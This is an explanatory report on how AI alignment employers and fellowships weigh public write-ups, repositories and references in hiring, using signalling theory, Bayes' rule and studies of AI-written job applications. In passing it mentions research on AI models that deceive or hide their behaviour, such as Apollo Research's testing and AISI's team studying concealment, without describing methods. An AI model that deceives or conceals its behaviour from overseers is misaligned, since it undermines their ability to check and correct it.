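# Public write-ups and code repositories as evidence of ability in hiring for AI alignment work

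## What is a public portfolio, and how do alignment organisations hire?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, especially once the systems are capable enough for a failure to do serious harm. The employers include AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, non-profits such as Redwood Research, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and university groups. Fellowships also select newcomers for paid research programmes, where they work under an experienced mentor for some months, often before their first job in the field.

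A public portfolio is work a candidate has posted where anyone can read it, as evidence of ability. Employers cannot observe research ability directly, so they infer it from signals, which are facts they can observe. These signals include portfolios, credentials that institutions grant (a degree, a past employer's name, a fellowship place), and references, which are judgements from people who have worked with the candidate.

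### The forms of public work

Much alignment writing first appears on LessWrong, a web forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for discussing human rationality. A typical post is a write-up, meaning an account of a research project, its evidence and its limits. Anyone can open an account, but according to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, moderators read every new user's first post and first comment before it goes live, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. They look for a clear introduction and some awareness of what others have already argued. The criteria don't require moderators to rerun experiments or check proofs. Once a user is approved, readers do most of the checking through votes and comments.

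The Alignment Forum is harder to post on. The LessWrong team launched it in 2018, on the same database as LessWrong, as a place for established researchers. Its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the number of members who can post without review at about 50 to 100, and a job in alignment does not by itself earn membership. Non-members can submit a piece directly and wait for a decision, which may take some days, or post it on LessWrong, where a member or an administrator may promote it. Promotion is a light form of expert selection, because it means that at least one such person thought the piece a good fit.

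A distillation explains existing research more clearly than the original source does, without claiming new results. Writing one takes time and understanding but no computing budget. Authors post distillations on the same forums or on their own blogs, where nobody checks them first. The nearest counterpart in a journal is the review article, which is harder to publish. The Decoder reported that arXiv, the main server for computer science papers, now takes reviews in that field only after a journal or conference has accepted them.

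Code goes into a repository, a public folder that keeps a history of changes, usually on the hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a free account can create one in a few minutes, and no one reviews the code before it appears. Other people can download the code and try to run it, but whether anyone does depends on luck and interest.

A preprint is a paper posted on a server such as arXiv without, or before, peer review. Authors need an endorsement before submitting their first paper in an arXiv subject category. For years, an email address at a known university or research institute was usually enough to get one automatically. Since 21 January 2026, an institutional address alone no longer qualifies, according to arXiv's *latest news* page. In mathematics, automatic endorsement requires both an institutional address and a claimed authorship of a paper already on arXiv, according to the site's *Math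 Endorsement* page. Other authors must find an established arXiv author to endorse them personally. Most alignment papers go to computer science, and The Next Web likewise describes a personal endorsement as a requirement for first-time submitters.

To get an endorsement, the author starts a submission, receives an endorsement link by email, looks up who wrote related papers, and sends the link to someone whom arXiv lists as eligible. One positive endorsement per category is enough. arXiv recommends asking someone the author already knows, which for a graduate student is the thesis adviser. A self-taught author often has to write to strangers, some of whom have grown wary. Martin Monperrus, a researcher who gets many such requests and says generative AI has increased them, published three checks that a requester must pass in order, starting with a verified LinkedIn profile.

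Endorsers confirm that a paper suits its subject area, but they do not vouch for its results. Volunteer moderators then check it quickly, and according to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page, the vast majority of submissions go up without any action by them. An employer who sees a preprint on a CV can therefore infer that the paper looked like research to people in the field, but not that anyone checked its findings. If the applicant is a newcomer without a university address, the employer can also infer that an established author was willing to endorse the paper.

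A workshop paper is the usual first step toward peer-reviewed publication. Workshops are small meetings held alongside large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Authors submit a short paper by a deadline, usually anonymously, and two or three researchers typically read it and recommend whether to accept it. Workshops welcome preliminary results and are generally easier to get into than the main conference, but a workshop paper is still the only form described here that ordinarily goes through peer review before it counts as published.

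### The steps of selection

The number and order of steps vary between employers, but they typically screen CVs, set a work test, interview candidates, check references and then make an offer.

Alignment organisations often ask for a short piece of writing with the CV. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, ask applicants to Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah leads, for a CV and, ideally, a note with one paragraph on why they would fit and another on why they want the job. A person reads the note. AISI also asks technical applicants for a CV and a short written statement, according to its *Careers* page.

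Candidates then take a direct test of skill. A work test is a time-limited task that resembles the job. AISI uses one or two skills assessments, which may be technical interviews or take-home coding tests. Even a small organisation can test many candidates. GovAI, a research group that works on AI governance rather than alignment, gives "getting a work test out to fifty candidates" as an example of the job's duties in its *Hiring Associate* advertisement. Google DeepMind's team instead holds a short screening interview at this stage, designed so that practice helps little.

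Interviews take up most of the remaining effort. The Google DeepMind team holds about four with "a fairly small number" of candidates, who can make unlimited use of coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code with little human direction) in the engineering interviews. Anthropic has candidates for technical roles write code live in shared online tools, and also asks about their experience and motivation, according to its *Shape how AI meets the world* page. AISI holds two to four interviews, one of them with its leadership. The institute needed specialists quickly and sought permission to hire without the fair and open competition that the civil service normally requires. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) lists multiple technical and behavioural interviews among the safeguards that AISI introduced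 in return.

Employers commonly ask for references shortly before an offer, although Google DeepMind's team, AISI and Anthropic don't mention them in their public descriptions of hiring. At Google DeepMind, the last few candidates have interviews to match them with a team, and the whole process usually takes at least a couple of months. Some AISI roles require national security vetting, for which the candidate may need two or more years of recent residence in the UK.

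### MATS and the scale of the competition

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is the fellowship mentioned most often in discussions of entry to the field, and it publishes more about its selection than employers do. The non-profit pairs fellows with mentors from companies, non-profits and government, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* describes the next cohort, which runs for 12 weeks from January to April 2027 and pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, with up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest to that date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Some fellows receive an extension of six months or more.

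MATS states that it selects about 4 to 7% of applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives detailed figures for summer 2026. It is part of an unsigned set of analyses from May 2026 that seems to be internal working material rather than an official announcement. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first stage, 804 reached the third, and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Another page in the set, *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, shows that the pool has grown from 878 completed applications three cohorts earlier.

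The same material describes how the stages worked. In the first, applicants submitted their background, experience and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum. In the second, language models scored the remaining applications against rubrics. For the empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants chose, the score was a weighted sum:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

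Technical execution combined machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. The research term was also multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience matched the research they were applying to do, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants' research skills both rate 8 out of 10, the one with directly relevant experience gains 4.0 points from that term and the one from a distant field gains 2.4. Mentors' research groups, which MATS calls streams, reviewed and ranked their applicants only in the third stage. By then 1,399 of the 2,203 applicants, nearly two-thirds, were out.

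Comparable numbers from employers are hard to find. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI describe their hiring steps without saying how many people apply. GovAI comes closest, saying in its *Hiring Manager* advertisement that it runs three or four hiring rounds at once and receives so many applications that it is "constrained on vetting capacity". A fellowship's acceptance rate is also an imperfect guide to a job's, since a fellowship fills more than a hundred places at once and invites people with little experience to apply.

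### Where public work comes into view

An employer can see a portfolio before its author applies for a job. The Alignment Forum's administrators expect many of the forum's researchers to see alignment posts on LessWrong, and the members they describe work at AI companies and research institutes. A researcher who likes a post can comment on it, propose a collaboration, or tell the author about an opening. None of the employers discussed here publishes a count of hires that began this way, so it is unclear how important this route is. Contacting employers directly works less well. Farquhar and Shah, for example, ask readers not to email them individually because they already get too many messages to answer.

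Once someone has applied, their portfolio is most visible at the CV screen. Anthropic invites applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of the CV, and MATS counts publications, blog posts and open-source projects as evidence of research ability. But a person screening hundreds of CVs may open one link or none, and in the summer 2026 MATS round, language models did the scoring before the third stage.

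Portfolios play little part in work tests, which are meant to compare candidates on the same task under the same conditions. The writing sample, which MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists among its possible evaluations, is a partial exception. Portfolios can also come up in interviews, where a candidate who posted a project should expect questions about the choices behind it. They can help indirectly with references too, because someone who first met the candidate through a post and then worked with them can give one.

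### Why self-taught candidates depend on it

A doctoral student in a well-known machine-learning group has a supervisor who can write a reference, a university email address and probably a co-authored paper, so an employer has plenty to assess even if the student has no blog and an empty GitHub page. A self-taught candidate may have no such credentials, and if they also have no public work, an employer screening their CV has very little to assess.

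BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses for people entering AI safety, interviewed more than ten hiring managers. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that they want people who have already proved themselves, either over years of work or with "a few impressive projects". Newcomers don't have the years, so they have to rely on projects. Anthropic reports that about half its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, but this may be less encouraging than it sounds, because about half also have PhDs and the two groups can overlap. For example, a physicist with a doctorate who has never trained a neural network is new to the field but has strong credentials.

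Applicants may also depend on a portfolio to show relevant experience. Under the MATS formula, an able programmer from another industry loses up to 40% of the research term for having worked on the wrong subject, and a self-directed alignment project may be their only experience that could count as direct. Similarly, the Google DeepMind team finds it hard to judge motivation from a CV when the applicant has never held a job related to extreme risks from AI.

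References are the hardest gap to fill alone. MATS describes its strongest applicants as having credible references, but a person who has studied at home for a year may know nobody who can comment on their research. MATS says publishing can partly solve this by helping applicants build a track record and "cultivate strong references". However, posting a first preprint on arXiv can require an endorsement from an existing arXiv author, the kind of contact a self-taught researcher lacks.

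## Why would an employer trust work posted in public?

Employers discount what candidates say about themselves, because every candidate has a reason to sound capable. Public work can stand in for a reference only if the employer has some reason to think that less able people would not have posted the same thing.

### The signalling model

The standard account of why employers trust such evidence comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, since an employer commits to a wage before finding out how productive the worker is. Most job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers rely on characteristics they can observe. Spence called those that applicants cannot choose, such as age, "indices", and those they can change through effort or expense, such as education, "signals". A public portfolio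 is a signal in this sense.

His critical assumption is that the signal costs productive workers less than it costs unproductive ones. He counted time and mental strain as costs along with money. If everyone faced the same cost and the same reward, everyone would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it. A difference in cost isn't enough, however. The benefit of sending the signal also has to fall between the two costs:

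cost to able candidates < benefit < cost to other candidates

An employer can treat a finished project as a mark of ability, without understanding it in detail, if only able candidates find it worthwhile to produce one. For illustration, suppose a solid research project improves a candidate's job prospects by an amount worth 300 hours of their time. An able candidate needs 150 hours to produce one, while a less able candidate, who has to learn the methods along the way and repeat failed experiments, needs 600. The able candidate would gain the equivalent of 150 hours by doing the project and the other would lose 300, so only the able candidate posts one.

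Now suppose AI tools cut the time each candidate needs by 90%, to 15 hours for the able candidate and 60 for the other. The able candidate still works four times as fast, but the project is now worth doing for both, so it no longer separates them. The employer could respond by expecting a larger project. One *k* times as large takes them 15*k* and 60*k* hours, so it separates them again if *k* is between 5 and 20. But if the tools bring both candidates down to 15 hours, no size of project will separate them.

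In Spence's example, one group of workers has a productivity of 1 and another has a productivity of 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 works, and the exact choice is partly a convention. Employers then find their belief confirmed, because every worker who reaches the threshold is productive. They learn no more from a threshold of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but the higher threshold costs the productive workers more. If the same holds for portfolios, the amount of work that candidates feel obliged to post could keep rising without employers learning anything extra.

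### Costly signals and direct evidence

Education in that example adds nothing to productivity, and employers never look at what the workers studied. A research project, by contrast, displays the skill itself. A reader can see whether the experiment rules out the obvious alternative explanation and whether the conclusion follows from the data. This direct evidence would be informative even if the project had taken no effort, just as a recital shows that someone can play the piano whether or not they found practising hard. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends the signalling model to firms that have some direct but imperfect information about workers, with some firms better informed than others, which is closer to the position of alignment employers.

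A research project is both a costly signal and direct evidence of ability, and which matters more depends on who reads it. An alignment researcher who studies it closely gets mostly direct evidence. A recruiter with hundreds of CVs may see only that the project exists and looks serious, and has to assume that a weaker candidate would not have managed it. Even for the expert reader, the effort is also some evidence of motivation, because spending 150 unpaid hours on alignment is easier for someone who cares about the subject.

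Public work is direct evidence of ability only if the candidate did it, and the reader of a forum post can't see who designed the experiment. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, directed an AI model that collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft of a paper about arXiv submissions. He disclosed this in the abstract, but otherwise readers would have had little way of knowing how the work was divided.

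### How far one project should move an employer

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update an employer should make. The numbers here are again invented. Suppose 10% of applicants are suitable for a job, and that 40% of the suitable applicants and 5% of the rest could produce a given project. Suppose also that everyone who could produce it does so. Among 1,000 applicants, 40 of the 100 suitable ones and 45 of the 900 others have the project. The probability that an applicant with the project is suitable is therefore

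40 / (40 + 45) = 47%

which is a large rise from 10%. If AI tools change the shares to 80% and 40%, then 80 suitable applicants and 360 others have the project, and the probability is only 80 / 440, or 18%. The project may be just as good as before. It tells the employer less because so many unsuitable applicants now have one like it.

| Invented case | Suitable applicants who could produce it | Others who could | Chance of being suitable with the project | Chance without it |
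|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |
| AI helps the others most | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| AI doubles both shares | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |

How informative a project is depends on the ratio between the two shares, which falls from 8 to 2 when AI mostly helps unsuitable applicants. If AI doubled both shares, the ratio would stay at 8 and the project would be as informative as before. The last column shows that an applicant without a project looks worse than before in both AI cases, so candidates can need a portfolio more even when having one impresses employers less.

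### What AI did to cover letters

The best evidence on how AI changes these ratios comes from job applications rather than research. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the writer had read the job post, understood the task and tailored the text to it. Near-copies of the same freelancer's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. Click records showed how long each freelancer took to apply after opening the job post.

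Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, freelancers' proposals worked much as the signalling model predicts. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. Freelancers who spent more time tended to score higher and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring of 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only about $15, and scores no longer predicted five-star work. Freelancers who used the site's own AI writing tool scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for all freelancers before ChatGPT, and those among them who spent more time on a proposal tended to score lower. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't observe it and could no longer infer it from the text.

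Galdin and Silbert also used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. In that market, employers hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and freelancers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation is more extreme than the actual data, in which employers still put some value on a good proposal in 2024. The simulated employers lose almost nothing overall, because the weaker freelancers charge less. An alignment employer that pays a set salary for a research post can't expect the same saving.

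Cui, Dias and Ye (2025, revised November 2026) studied the release of the AI writing tool on the same site in more detail in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. The site released the tool in April 2023 only to members on its more expensive plans, so they could compare freelancers with and without access, using 5.8 million applications from January to September of that year. The tool made cover letters more tailored, especially for freelancers who had previously tailored them least. After its release, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%, with a larger fall among employers who had hired recently.

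The correlation between those employers' replies and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%. This favours people with a track record over newcomers. But Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages in the five months after the release. This doesn't refute the simulation, since totals can stay the same while different people get the jobs, but it gives no sign of large damage.

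AI assistance does not always make text less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or start-up funding, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and could then use it to improve the pitch. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing tried to tell which writers had real experience. Access to ChatGPT increased their errors by 4 to 9% on average. But it made their judgements of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate, because it helped the experts among those writers more than the non-experts. In the invented example, the effect depends on whether the tools raise the share among suitable applicants faster than among the others.

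### From cover letters to research projects

The percentages from Freelancer.com don't apply to research projects. Before ChatGPT, freelancers averaged under two minutes per application, and Galdin and Silbert assume that text written so quickly contains no information about ability apart from the effort behind it. When writing takes little effort, a cover letter loses nearly all its usefulness, but a good research project is still useful because a reader can check its data, code and result.

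The lesson about polished prose seems to apply to research write-ups too. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024, using word patterns in the abstracts to identify probable AI assistance. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern. The method misses AI text that has been heavily edited, and it can't show that AI caused the reversal. Still, this is the closest available evidence on research write-ups, and it suggests that an employer should give little credit for sophisticated prose. This especially affects distillations,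 because clear explanation is most of what they offer.

Those preprints date from a time when AI mainly helped with the writing. Now it can do much of the research as well. Contaldi found that growth in arXiv submissions sped up between December 2025 and February 2026, just after companies released models that could work independently for long stretches. In mathematics, the number of papers with a single author rose by 70% within a year. In October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written work. The surge did not appear in arXiv's main artificial intelligence category, but submissions there had already been growing by about 47% a year. Paper counts don't measure quality, but they suggest that many more people can now finish a paper alone. The Bayesian example depends on the share of people who can finish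 a project alone. Nobody has measured that share for alignment projects, so the example's fall from 47% to 18% illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate.

There is a good argument that some help from AI shouldn't count against a candidate. Google DeepMind's engineering interviews already allow coding agents, and someone who directs one to a sound result has shown a useful skill. The employer still needs to know whether the candidate made the important decisions, and the finished project may not reveal that.

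If employers can't check posted work, they are likely to fall back on credentials. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, modelled an employer who sees each applicant's qualifications and work history, along with materials that some applicants can embellish more easily than others. As those differences grow, the best hiring rule comes closer to ignoring the materials and selecting on qualifications and history alone. That would shut out most self-taught candidates. Qian and Yu propose accepting applicants with strong records directly and keeping a separate route through which some of the others can be accepted on the basis of their materials. For a portfolio to work as such a route, the employer needs a way to check it.

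### Interviews as a check on authorship

Employers usually check the work by asking the candidate about it. Yong and Joseph, a machine-learning researcher and a programme manager at Constellation, the non-profit behind the Astra Fellowship, describe these interviews in an advice post on LessWrong. Interviewers may ask a candidate to walk through a project, say what they would do differently, name the experiments they would have liked to run with more time, and explain what would change their mind about a conclusion. Candidates should be ready to defend their research question, assumptions and design decisions, and to explain surprising results. When an interviewer pushes back, a good candidate changes their position only if the objection is strong.

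Yong and Joseph present these questions as tests of judgement and communication, but the questions also test whether the candidate did the work. Consider a project that compares two ways of detecting deception in a language model. The write-up reports the comparison that worked. The person who ran it will also remember the dataset they rejected, the result that turned out to be a bug, and the reason they stopped at three models instead of ten. Someone who had an agent do everything would have to reconstruct these details afterwards. Asking what experiment should come next is a stronger test, because the answer isn't in the write-up and a good one depends on knowing which doubts the results leave open. The interview restores the difference in effort that Spence's model relies on, since the real author needs much less time to prepare than anyone else.

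In the invented example, 80 suitable applicants and 360 others had the project once AI tools were available. If 90% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the others could defend it in an interview, 72 of each would pass, and the probability that someone who passes is suitable would be 50%, up from 18% with the project alone. That is slightly higher than the probability with the project alone before AI. But the employer would have to interview 440 people, where previously it had 85 projects to consider. An employer short of interviewers will have to screen most of these applicants out first, probably on credentials.

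Nobody appears to have measured how well such questions expose borrowed work, and Yong and Joseph offer their advice as personal opinion. There is some evidence that interviews reveal things that documents don't. In two experiments described in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. But success in one interview may partly predict success in another because both reward fluent talkers. Candidates can also rehearse, and AI systems are good at generating likely questions about a project. Someone who rehearses until they can explain every decision and respond to new objections has learned a good deal about the research, even if they didn't do it. They may also come across better than a nervous candidate who did the work.

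### Employers' rules on AI use

Interviews can only serve as a check if candidates answer for themselves, and employers have begun to publish rules about this. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic at first asked applicants in its job advertisements, "Please do not use AI assistants during the application process," because it wanted to assess their interest and communication skills without AI in between.

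In July 2025, Anthropic replaced its ban on using AI in applications with *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025). Applicants should write the first draft of their CV and application answers themselves, and may then use Claude, the company's AI model, to refine them. They may also use it to research the company and practise for interviews, but not in take-home assessments or live interviews unless Anthropic says so. The examples of forbidden use include asking Claude to write the answers for an AI safety researcher application, which would produce generic text and experiences the applicant never had.

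The restriction on take-home work has a practical reason, which is that AI can match strong candidates on some tests. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that Anthropic has used since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make its models run faster. More than 1,000 candidates have taken it. New versions of Claude kept catching up with them, and The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that the company had to revise the test three times. Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer a recent model, matched the best candidates within the two-hour limit. Anthropic responded with a new test that has unusual constraints and is modelled on programming puzzles. A portfolio project is easier to complete with AI than any of these tests, because the candidate chooses the problem and has no time limit.

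Companies outside alignment have quite different rules on candidates' use of AI. Amazon told its recruiters in 2025 to disqualify candidates caught using AI in interviews, Fortune reported. Datadog (2026), a software company, accepts AI help with CVs and cover letters but may disqualify applicants who misuse AI or fail to disclose it. CoderPad, which makes software for coding interviews, allows AI in all its interviews as long as candidates are open about it, and expects to ask them to use it. Candidates have to check each employer's rules, and sometimes the rules for each stage. Employers depend heavily on candidates' honesty because software for detecting AI text is error-prone, as Cui and colleagues point out.

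Anthropic's guidance covers application forms, assessments and interviews, but has no rule for work that candidates posted before applying. Anthropic does ask applicants to be transparent about their use of AI. Candidates can apply the same standard to a portfolio by stating in each write-up which parts an AI system wrote or ran and which decisions they made themselves. Interviewers can then use those statements to choose their first questions.

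## What do people who hire for alignment work say they look for?

Interviewers can ask about a candidate's posted work only if something in the application has already earned the candidate an interview. Many employers say in job advertisements, careers pages and survey replies that they want to see public work. In longer conversations, though, people who hire have said they learn more from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate.

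### Statements in favour of public work

The broadest support for posting comes from *Survey results* (September 2025), a report by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours on a survey of 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well. Respondents strongly emphasised making work public. They suggested showing projects, writing posts and comments, making videos, and building useful things with AI and sharing them. Employers need to know that an applicant can do the work, and they also want someone proactive, energetic and reasonable. Sensible comments on other people's research could be evidence that an applicant is reasonable, even if the applicant has no results of their own to report.

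The survey is less useful for research jobs than its size suggests. The respondents hire for many kinds of role, and the people they find hardest to recruit include chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. Several thought that, except for technical research, a course or fellowship could teach enough about AI to someone with one to three years of experience in a relevant skill. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many respondents gave the advice to publish, or which roles they were hiring for.

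Anthropic invites candidates to put such work at the top of their CV because, it says, it cares what people can do and not where they learned it. But one good post may not be enough. In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a job advertisement online in January 2026, Anthropic looks for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It also wants people who like writing up their results "even when they're null". A physicist with ten papers and a short interpretability project would fit this description better than a self-taught candidate with one excellent interpretability post and no other research.

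Hobbhahn (2023) makes the fullest argument for public projects in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, which asks the reader to imagine two applicants for an interpretability job. Both have a decent background in machine learning and share the organisation's aims. Candidate A has interesting project ideas. Candidate B also has good ideas, and has spent three months on an interpretability project with public code.

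The employer can judge B's skills from the project. B finished it, published the code and wrote a report, which is evidence of productivity and persistence. B then applied for a job in the same area, so B probably enjoyed the work. B will also need less time to become useful. B's three extra months are a small addition to the five or so years of education both candidates have, but Hobbhahn thinks they make a huge difference to the employer because so much about A remains uncertain.

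Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He was writing in a personal capacity and had conducted roughly 70 to 100 interviews that year. His two candidates are hypothetical and differ only in the project. Employers rarely compare candidates who are otherwise so similar. An employer might instead have to choose between B and someone with no public code who has spent a year working with one of the employer's collaborators. A project like B's is also weaker evidence of persistence than it was in 2023, because a coding agent can now do much of the programming.

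Hobbhahn mainly advises people to get better at the work they want to be hired for and then provide evidence of it. He does not recommend posting for its own sake, and he warns against joining many projects for visibility without contributing much to them. He also says that working alone is much harder than working with a mentor or collaborators.

Employers may set a high standard for that evidence. The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot wanted people who could start with little help, and BlueDot illustrates this with composite profiles. One describes a research lead, a recognised expert with publications and collaborations who can take a study from the first question to the final presentation. Another describes an engineer who has shipped good code at a large technology company or a fast-moving start-up. These are fairly senior people, so the profiles are little guide to what would impress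 an employer filling a junior post. BlueDot also has its own free course to promote, which it recommends at the end of its account and describes as a strong signal of motivation to employers.

### Why a colleague's endorsement can count for more

MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It concluded that the most informative signal was having worked with the candidate directly, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. Either gave "far richer evidence than credentials, interviews, or even publications", which is discouraging for candidates who have built a public portfolio alone.

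MATS Research attributes this to a shortage of supervisors. Many capable juniors want to enter the field, but few senior researchers can train them, and each can supervise only a few well. Money doesn't solve this quickly, because an organisation that can pay for five more juniors may have nobody free to guide them. It therefore looks for people who can work almost independently from the start. It also becomes more wary of hiring the wrong person, because a struggling recruit takes up time that the senior researcher could have given to someone else.

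A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this changes the evidence that an employer needs. Suppose a recruit who can work independently is worth 10 to the employer, and one who needs constant help costs it 6 overall. If *p* is the probability that the candidate can work independently, hiring them is worthwhile when

10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 37.5%. Now suppose senior staff are so short of time that the wrong recruit costs 20. The employer then needs *p* to be above 67%. The 47% from the earlier Bayes' rule example would satisfy the first employer but not the second, who would want further evidence from someone who knows the candidate. An employer with many good applicants can be stricter still, since it can reject an acceptable candidate and expect to find a better one.

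A former supervisor can provide that evidence because they know whether the candidate needed daily help, how fast the experiments went, and what happened when a result turned out to be wrong. A finished paper shows little of this. MATS Research reports that employers would like mentors to fill in a standard evaluation for each fellow, covering independence, speed, communication and research taste. Research taste is the judgement to choose promising questions, design informative experiments and drop failing ones.

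The employer also has to know how to interpret the praise. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant", so an ordinary academic reference carries little information. A reference is more useful if it comes from a researcher whom the employer knows and who has described other candidates as merely good. This puts self-taught candidates at a disadvantage even if they can find a referee, because the employer may not know the referee.

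A solo project may be better evidence of independence than a fellowship paper. Employers told MATS Research that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. Someone who chose a question, ran the experiments and finished a sound write-up without a mentor has done some of what those employers want to see. But they may find it hard to prove that they did the work alone, because they have no supervisor to confirm it.

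The shortage of supervisors doesn't explain every employer's behaviour. Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to take on more people but could not get approval for the posts. The evidence is fairly informal, because John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote them up as a synthesis of impressions, without counting how many people held each view. MATS Research also has a stake in the result, because it runs a fellowship in which newcomers can earn this kind of endorsement, and it asks for donations alongside the findings. Still, the criticism of three-month projects applies to its own programme, which suggests that it did not report only what suited it.

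### Motivation and working style

Employers also look for qualities that a research project shows only indirectly. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team names mission alignment, agency and teamwork in its July 2026 call for applicants. Mission alignment means believing that AI with broadly human-level abilities might arrive soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to act. Agency means starting things without being told to and making good choices under uncertainty. Teamwork includes putting the team's needs first.

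Publications and blog posts are not on this list, although a portfolio could be evidence of some of the qualities that are. A candidate who started an alignment project in their spare time has shown some agency and probably some concern about the subject. If they worked alone, the project is weak evidence of teamwork. A joint project might be better evidence of it if the write-up makes clear who did what.

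Google DeepMind's team asks candidates to highlight the parts of their CV most relevant to what it wants, so a link to a personal website with no explanation leaves the reader too much to work out. Candidates can also explain their relevance in the short note that accompanies the CV. The team recommends "simple blunt language", accepts bullet points, and warns that the person reading is "made sad by jargon and empty phrases". Candidates who haven't had a relevant job need to give their real reasons for moving into the field. If they are self-taught, one plain sentence about why they chose a project might help more than a long description of its methods.

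The choice of project can also show whether a candidate shares an employer's approach to research. The Google DeepMind team prefers producing evidence to doing advocacy, though it says advocacy matters in some circumstances, and it focuses more on future systems than current ones. For example, it studied when training a model on its written reasoning is risky, instead of building demonstrations of such training going badly. A candidate whose portfolio consists of alarming demonstrations might be very capable and still look like a poor fit to the team. Another employer might value the same demonstrations highly.

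Small organisations have a further reason to care about motivation. According to BlueDot, they can't match the salaries of big technology companies, so they look for people with reasons other than pay. They want candidates to explain in their own terms why the work matters, and ideally to have made career choices that reflect this. Redwood Research's short list of criteria starts with a deep interest in AI safety. It also includes communication and collaboration skills and, for technical roles, experience with machine learning and software engineering. The list doesn't mention public work, but Redwood points applicants who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra.

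### Research engineering

Research engineers build the software that experiments run on, while research scientists decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. Many alignment jobs combine the two. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed in June 2026, the AI Security Institute asked applicants for a team studying whether AI models can hide their behaviour to say which role they leaned towards. Engineers needed strong software skills, production-quality Python, experience of working with language models at scale, and an understanding of what researchers need. Open-source contributions were a useful extra.

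Both kinds of applicant must also have a track record of relevant, high-quality work, which can consist of "technical publications, blog posts, or other publicly visible contributions". This is the clearest requirement for public work among these employers. It suits self-taught candidates unusually well, because a blog post can count as well as a publication. Engineers must still meet the engineering requirements, and one who satisfies this requirement with a public tool that researchers use could still lack the required experience with large models.

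Experience is a bigger obstacle for some engineering jobs. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, asks infrastructure engineers for at least eight years of professional cloud experience, which a personal repository can't replace. METR's general opening for technical staff, listed in June 2026, has no minimum number of years. It is mainly for a team that runs evaluations (tests of abilities and behaviour) on each new AI model. The team values execution and software engineering more than research science, and the criteria include leading large projects and setting standards for code quality across an organisation.

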